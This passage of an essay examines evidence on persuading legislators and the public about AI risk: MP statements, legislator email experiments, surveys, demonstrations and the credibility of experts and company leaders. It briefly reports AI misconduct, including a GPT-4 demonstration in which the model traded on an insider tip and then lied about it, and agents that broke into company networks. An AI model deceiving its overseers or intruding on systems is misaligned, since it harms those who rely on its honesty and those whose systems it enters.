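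García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that parliamentarians understand the issue and care about it. Signing the statement is good evidence that they care, or are at least willing to be seen to care, but weak evidence that they understand. The statement doesn't explain how an AI system could come to pursue the wrong goal, so a person can agree with all of it without knowing how that could happen. Someone may also sign because of one part. An MP who thinks governments should keep their promises could support the last sentence and have no view on the first.

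Her description of how support spread gives another reason for caution. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, existing supporters began making introductions, constituents sent more emails, and MPs found it easier to join once colleagues they trusted had done so. Later signatures therefore depended more on who had already signed than the first ones did. People who agreed to a meeting were also probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the invitation, and there was no comparison group.

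A signature also doesn't mean support for ControlAI's main aim, because the statement asks for regulation and doesn't mention a ban. ControlAI has since drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Signatories of the statement don't necessarily support the bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills from individual MPs very rarely become law.

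ControlAI could test with little effort whether parliamentarians understand and remember what they are told in its briefings. A week after each briefing, someone other than the briefer could ask the parliamentarian why an AI system might resist being switched off when nobody had programmed it to, and what the government would have to do to prevent that.

### Stories, expert information and politicians' existing views

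The best experiment on legislators and AI tested what gets their attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly assigned offices to receive a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and randomly varied whether the email presented AI as a matter of technological competition or of ethics. They then recorded who clicked on links to further material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

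Expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, compared with the background email. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the background email, about 13 would have responded to either of the other emails. The researchers treat stories and expert information as equally effective, and found no difference between the competition and ethics versions. Offices in more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy responded more.

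*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), a plain-language summary, calls stories "just as persuasive" as expert information and suggests that they help legislators get up to speed quickly. The experiment doesn't support either claim very well. A click shows that someone in the office, possibly an assistant, was curious. The researchers didn't measure what anyone learned, whether legislators changed their minds or how they voted. They also sent the emails in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, when an email about AI policy would have been more novel.

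Still, a briefer need not assume that politicians listen only to stories or only to evidence. A story about an agent that broke into a company's computers may get her the meeting, and she can bring the figures to it.

Getting politicians to interpret evidence fairly may be harder than getting them to open an email. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians figures on the performance of public and private services. Many misread figures that conflicted with their existing views, and giving them more evidence made this worse. Left and right have long argued over public and private services, so the result may not apply to AI as long as parties have no fixed positions on it.

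Schiff observes in *How new issues become polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan, but this may not last. The paper uses a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states and debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to examine how partisanship takes hold. It does not test which messages persuade legislators, and no newer experiment appears to have tested explanations of catastrophic AI risk on sitting legislators.

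### Teneo's survey of MPs

For *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), Teneo, which advises companies on how to communicate, surveyed 102 British MPs, 2,004 adults and 502 technology professionals in early 2026. It showed MPs six arguments against increasing the use of AI in the UK and asked which would be "most persuasive to MPs". It asked technology professionals to guess what would persuade MPs to oppose a bigger role for AI, and asked members of the public which drawback they considered most important.

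| Argument against wider use of AI | MPs | Technology professionals' guesses about MPs | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and abuse | 31% | 21% | 22% |
| Unpredictable harm | 29% | 23% | 24% |
| Loss of middle-income jobs | 17% | 19% | 15% |
| Damage to creative industries | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| Electricity and other resources | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Surveillance and bias | 5% | 17% | 11% |

The fraud argument is close to cyber misuse, since it concerns people using AI to scam, manipulate or disrupt. The unpredictable harm argument is that AI is developing faster than the rules meant to control it and may do large-scale or irreversible damage. This is the closest argument on the list to loss of control, but an MP could also choose it because she thinks regulators are slow.

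The MPs said what would persuade MPs, not what had persuaded them. Some may have given their own opinion and others their guess about colleagues. The gap between the top two arguments is about two people, which is too small to mean anything. The party differences are almost as unreliable. Among Labour MPs, 20% chose the argument about jobs, compared with 5% of Conservatives, but the survey included only 21 Conservatives, so that 5% is one MP.

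Teneo says the technology industry is misreading its audiences, but it sells communications advice and so has an obvious reason to say this. Few technology professionals guessed correctly, partly because two arguments were nearly tied and each person could pick only one. As a group, they put the two safety arguments first and second, as MPs did. Their clearest mistake was to expect MPs to care about surveillance and bias three times as much as MPs said they did.

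Teneo also ran an experiment, though on the public and only with arguments in favour of AI. Among the one sixth of adults who read no argument, 45% supported increasing the use of AI. The rest each read one argument of about 150 words. Support was 56% after the argument that AI would improve public services, 52% after the one about everyday life, 48% after the one about British economic success, 46% after the one about personal prosperity and 45% after the one that AI can be developed safely.

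Teneo concludes that only the argument about public services changed minds. The 11-point rise in support after that argument is unlikely to be chance, even with five arguments compared. But the difference between 56% support after that argument and 52% after the one about everyday life could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the public services argument works better. It measured support straight after people read the arguments, and the effect may have faded.

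About six in ten readers found the reassuring argument believable and relevant, yet it didn't raise support at all. Teneo rightly concludes that asking people what they find convincing can identify arguments that don't change their views. This is the most useful lesson for anyone briefing legislators, and it also applies to Teneo's own question to MPs about reassurances. Just 10% of MPs chose the testing of advanced models by a government institute and 25% chose keeping a human in the loop, but nobody knows whether either would change an MP's vote.

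### Demonstrations and tabletop exercises

A demonstration can settle whether something is possible. In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing by playing a recording of what sounded like his own voice. Software had cloned the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words.

Misalignment is harder to stage, but Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, demonstrated it at the British government's AI Safety Summit later that year. It gave GPT-4 the job of trading shares for an invented company, pressured it to make money and gave it an illegal inside tip. The model traded on the tip and then denied doing so, though nobody had told it to break the law or lie.

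People watching a demonstration should ask how many times the demonstrators tried. Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in only some of its attempts, so a presenter could have shown legislators either a complete success or a failure. Neither would mislead them if she also said how many of the attempts succeeded, but people tend to remember a vivid scene longer than a success rate.

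In a tabletop exercise, officials play roles such as a company head, a minister or a foreign government, and make decisions as a facilitator reveals what happens next. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players steer countries and companies through the development of advanced AI. The facilitators saw races destabilise the game and thought that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding disaster. That may be true of the real world, but the conclusion also partly reflects the rules the designers wrote, so players should ask whether they would have drawn a different lesson under different rules.

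Exercises teach more reliable lessons when they test a procedure. The New York City Council could test its kill switch with an exercise based on the events of July. The first card would say that a monitoring tool at an AI company has raised an alarm and that staff on call have advised carrying on. The second would say that the company has closed a gap and restarted its test. The third would say that somebody has broken into another company and nobody knows who. At each point, councillors would have to say who would tell the city and what exactly it would switch off. Even if they disagreed about the chance of extinction, they would probably discover that the city would hear nothing until the agents had already left, and that a duty to report alarms has to come before a switch.

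### Written assessments

Of these channels, only a written assessment lets experts set out a disagreement at length. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit, mostly describes disagreements in words rather than numbers. Its 2025 edition reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention, and it doesn't choose a probability. It separately notes broad agreement that the systems existing at the time lacked the necessary capabilities.

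Describing the three groups of experts separately is more informative than giving an average, and it doesn't imply false precision. A minister can see that two of the three groups would want her to act, but she can't tell how many experts belong to each group or what probability "fairly unlikely" means.

Wording that many governments can accept tends to be vague. The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for peers, quotes the line "substantial risks may arise" from the declaration that countries signed at the 2023 summit. Almost any government could agree that risks "may" arise, so signing commits it to very little. The Library's briefing is more useful where it explains the legal position, because it shows peers what a bill would have to add. The UK has told its regulators that being able to intervene in an AI system's operations is vital, but the principles behind that guidance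 are not law.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the *International AI Safety Report* has changed a decision. Officials cite it, but people also cite reports to support what they already meant to do. The best evidence that research can change policy comes from an experiment on tax collection in Brazil. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, invited randomly chosen mayors to a session about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Learning about the studies made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters.

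The mayors heard about one cheap measure that they could introduce themselves and that researchers had already tried. Legislators who read about losing control of AI have no comparable option, because no one has tested a remedy for a disaster that hasn't happened and the report deliberately recommends none. Incident reporting comes closest, because it costs companies little, other industries already do it, and a legislator can find out within a year or two whether the reports arrive.

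## How the speaker's identity and interests affect belief

Listeners who can't assess an argument usually judge the person making it. A New York councillor who heard Jacob Coxon say that humanity would probably lose control of AI had no way to check his forecast, but she could ask how he knew, whether other people with his experience agreed, and what he stood to gain.

It is often sensible to believe a claim because of who is making it. Airline passengers can't assess a pilot's decision to turn back, but the pilot can see the instruments, most other pilots would read them the same way, and the airline would find out if she had invented the problem. Some claims about AI meet the same conditions. Coxon had worked at two leading companies, so he was well placed to say whether people there still checked AI-written code carefully, and his former colleagues could contradict him. His forecast is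 different, because experts disagree about it and it may be years before anyone knows whether he was right. A listener can reasonably believe him about the code and reserve judgement about the forecast.

Speakers can also reduce the need for trust by explaining things simply. In Cooper, Bennett and Sukel's mock trial, a scientist's credentials influenced jurors mainly when his testimony was complicated.

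### Whom Americans trust

AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026*, a poll of 1,036 US adults in July and August 2026, asked what makes people likely to believe information. About half (49%) said they were very or extremely likely to believe something that scientists had verified. The figure was 39% for an academic institution, 19% for federal agencies, 17% for the media and 13% for a business. The highest figure was 60%, for information "based in data", though people who can't check the data have to trust whoever collected it. The question was about information in general, not AI. AP-NORC also found that trust in information from the federal government had fallen on a range of issues since 2024.

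The Next Web reports that 67% of Americans told the Pew Research Center they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. These answers are about competence and conduct, not whether people believe what the government or companies say. Someone who expects a company to behave badly may be more willing to believe its admission that its product is dangerous.

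Scientists have an advantage over companies and governments, but not with everyone. Eom and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats see AI as about equally risky but differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. In the group that thought science should have the most authority, 75% supported AI research, compared with 50% of the group that thought it should have the least. Similar shares of the two groups, 48% and 53% respectively, rated AI as highly risky for society. Scientists who warn about AI therefore can't assume that the people who worry about it are the same people who are most inclined to trust them.

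### Experiments that change the messenger

Researchers can test whether the source matters by giving people the same message from different sources. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could save energy, and others read that it could use as much electricity as a whole country. Each message cited either scientific work or a news article, and a comparison group read no message.

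The content of the message had a large effect on people's views. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 28 points when it cited a scientist and by 30 when it cited the news. The source clearly affected only one of many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and that difference could be due to chance.

This is weak evidence that messengers don't matter, because the two versions differed by only a few words, the scientist was unnamed, and the news articles reported scientists' findings anyway. Neither source had anything obvious to gain. Brodeur and colleagues do cite an earlier study of home heating in which the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness made no difference either. A stronger test for AI would compare a scientist with the head of a company that is about to sell shares.

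Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment in China in which 635 adults each viewed an invented post from the social network Weibo for 40 seconds in April 2026. The post described either a "visible" or an "invisible" AI risk and was attributed to one of six sources: scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. Zhang released the raw data in June 2026 with a description of the design but no findings.

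Each source had only about 106 readers, so the experiment could detect a moderate advantage for one source over another but would probably miss a small one. Unusually, participants rated their trust in science both before and after reading, so the data could show whether an alarming post reduces the trust that makes people listen to scientists.

In a study of health crises in China, Zhang et al. (2025) describe a "paradox of trust" in which people who trust the government follow its rules more readily but are less careful because they see less danger. Similarly, people might believe an official warning about AI but worry less because they assume that somebody is dealing with the risk.

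Two other experiments tested the effect of telling readers that an AI wrote a text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people found policy arguments no less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. Each argument contained expert sources and a quotation, so readers could rely on an authority other than the AI. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested 433 people and found that disclosing AI authorship made correct scientific information seem less credible. The results are compatible because a reader can find a text less credible and still move towards its conclusion.

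### Former employees

People who have left AI companies have seen unreleased systems and private decisions, and they no longer need an employer's approval to speak. Some also risked or gave up money when they left. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He thinks Coxon probably gave up millions.

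Critics reply that a former employee may not know much. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, notes that Coxon was 27 and had been at Anthropic for four months. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticises journalists for assuming that the people who make the technology know best. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", where insiders are believed and critics are put in a box marked "sceptics". Knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on epidemics, power grids or governments, and most accounts of extinction involve at least one of these.

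People who resign over AI risk are also a biased sample. An engineer who thinks the danger is small has no reason to resign over it, and newspapers would not report his decision to stay. A resignation can be a tactic as well as a protest. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that quitting while raising the alarm "obviously works", while Scott Alexander opposes urging everyone to do it.

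When AI insiders give up money, that is good evidence that their worries are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts their sincerity but still sees no reason to believe them. He says that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the same intellectual community, the Rationalists. If he is right, ten worried insiders are weaker evidence than ten independent opinions, because they may all have learned the argument from the same few people.

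A lay listener can learn more by asking for details. When asked how AI would end humanity, Coxon mentioned a new virus or a "hacking spree" against infrastructure, an answer that GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* described as unclear. His first-hand account of how companies work is more valuable than that answer.

### Academics paid as witnesses

Russell charged Musk's side $5,000 an hour, but a fee doesn't show that a witness changed his opinion for money. Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book about the dangers of AI, in 2019, years before the trial. A professor also has a reputation to protect, and opposing lawyers will look for anything he has written that contradicts his testimony.

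The selection of experts is a bigger problem than their payment. Lawyers look for an expert who already agrees with them, so the experts jurors hear are unlikely to be typical. Taking a side may also change an expert's judgement. Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, had more than 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assess the same offenders' files. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than did those who thought they were working for the defence. The experts were probably not lying, which makes the bias harder for jurors to spot.

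### Campaign groups that test their own messages

Campaigners usually state their aim openly, and some publish results unfavorable to their cause. Seismic, for example, which wants AI regulation, reported that people rank AI below several other problems. But a group that tests messages and keeps the most persuasive can end up with a misleading message as easily as an accurate one.

Groups that evaluate themselves may also overstate their successes. For example, Kestin and Soares described their Harvard audience's new answers as "belief updating", although they hadn't tested what anyone had learned.

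Campaigners often collect experts' signatures to gain credibility. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the early signatories and heard from 37. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and most did not foresee the catastrophe that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents did agree that companies were moving too fast. They are not a representative sample, and the student paper has not been peer reviewed. Still, the replies show that an expert may sign a letter only because they want the public to pay attention.

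### Company leaders and the charge of marketing

Heads of AI companies see their newest systems first, so they can know about a danger months before an independent researcher does. They also have more to gain from what the public believes than any other speaker. Conservatives in Engagious' dial tests were unmoved by the fears of three company heads.

One criticism is that the warnings are advertising. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warning people AI could end civilisation also implies it can handle a few work emails. Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio replies that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether or not anyone intends it. A Croatian news report, 24sata's *Zašto nam tech divovi govore da će nas AI sve pobiti?*, calls this "criti-hype",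 the scholar Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it.

The other charge is *regulatory capture*, in which a company steers the rules to suit itself. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes a newer version of the charge, after the company's shares went on sale at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It claims that the outside auditors Amodei wants would come from a network of people with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The article is openly hostile, and its claims about personal ties need independent checking. Its concern about auditors' independence is fair, though, because an auditor who depends on a company's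 money may hesitate to fail its models.

AI companies could also benefit from a slowdown. GZERO Media points out that they are short of money and data centres, so they might welcome a pause that their rivals also had to observe.

Alexander gives the fullest reply, pointing out that most of the researchers who gave such worried answers to AI Impacts' 2024 survey were academics, not company staff. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, are both alarmed, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared a major prize with them, is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

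These facts make it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fear to sell shares. They don't rebut Serazio's argument, because a sincere belief can still be good for business, and a company can choose when and how forcefully to voice it. However, regulatory capture is a risky strategy, because legislators who hear that a product might kill everyone could ban it.

The people making the accusation have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the claim that AI warnings are a "psyop" because they want to avoid regulation. He concedes that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings and deserve scepticism. Dismissing speakers because they have an interest would discredit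 almost everyone in this argument.

### What would tell concern from self-interest

A warning normally counts for more when it hurts the person who gives it, but whether a company's warning hurts the company depends on the product. A ladder maker who admits that its ladders collapse will lose customers, while a sports-car maker who says its cars are too fast for most drivers may gain some. AI companies make both kinds of statement. "Our systems may soon be powerful enough to endanger everyone" is more like the sports-car maker's statement. "Our agents broke into another company and we didn't notice" is more like the ladder maker's, so listeners should give it more weight.

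Several other kinds of evidence could help, and some already exist for Anthropic.

| Evidence | Suggests real concern | Suggests self-interest | Anthropic's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Warnings began before the speaker had anything to sell. | Warnings grow louder before a share sale or a vote. | Amodei was worried in 2013, but he called for a slowdown shortly before the share sale. |
| Cost | The company gives up something that its rivals keep. | The sacrifice is cheap or falls mainly on rivals. | It says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but the cost is unclear. |
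| Rules | It supports rules that would bind its own unreleased models. | It supports weak rules that would replace stronger ones. | It backed California's law on catastrophic risk, then circulated a federal bill that would override some state law. |
| Admissions | It describes its own failures in full. | It stresses danger in general and plays down its own failures. | It disclosed break-ins by its models, but told Congress that faulty test settings were to blame. |

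Much of this record comes from an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei listed costly decisions, such as delaying the release of Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin listed apparent counterexamples, including Anthropic's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and its withdrawal of a promise to slow down on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. thezvi thinks Amodei's examples did cost Anthropic a lot, but suspects that other pressures forced some of them.

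Anthropic's draft bill is the most revealing item, because a company has to be specific when it writes a law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong national standard, and that the company would revise the text. thezvi didn't think the draft's standard was strong. If the revised bill gives regulators real power to block Anthropic's own models, the charge of regulatory capture will look weaker.

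Internal documents would be even better evidence, because a company has little reason to advertise to its own staff. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of a 2017 presentation to OpenAI's executives, in which an adviser hired by Amodei proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid a "catastrophic" race. This suggests that Amodei's concern was real before he had his own company. A court or legislature could demand more recent documents from every large developer and compare them with what its leaders say in public. This would show whether the leaders believe their warnings, though the warnings could still be wrong.

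### Explaining and manipulating

Manipulation usually works by keeping something from listeners that would change their minds. A speaker can try to persuade people, or frighten them when the danger justifies it, without manipulating them.

Some speakers disclose an interest that could affect whether audiences believe them. Fortune (2025) reports that when the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", he said that his firm had invested in it. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, tells readers that he is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies before he criticises science-fiction accounts of AI disaster as "primarily a vessel for fear". A reader may still agree with him, but knows to ask whether he has left out anything that would help those companies.

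Lin and Zhang's experiment suggests that an honest label can make people doubt something true. Disclosure can also fail to protect people from biased advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. A speaker with a conflict of interest should therefore also give listeners a way to check her claims, such as a document or the name of a well-informed opponent.

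Selective examples can mislead people even if every example is true. A campaigner might describe how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without mentioning that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its ordinary products. A lobbyist might call the same event a badly configured test and leave out the alarm that staff dismissed two weeks earlier. Each could defend every sentence, but their listeners would form opposite and equally incomplete views of what happened.

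Speakers can test their own arguments by asking whether a listener would still agree after hearing the best objection. The campaigner who wants a ban on more powerful models could mention the missing safeguards and still argue that a company unable to contain its agents in a test shouldn't build stronger ones. The lobbyist who calls AI warnings a sales pitch could mention what Amodei was saying in 2013. If either would rather the audience never heard these facts, the argument probably depends on the audience not knowing them.

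Organisers can test whether a speaker won support only by leaving out the strongest objection. A few days after the talk, they could send that objection to a random half of the audience, in words that its supporters accept, then ask everyone the same questions again. Some people should change their minds because the objection is new to them. If most of the support disappeared among those who received it, the speaker would have persuaded them only by leaving it out.
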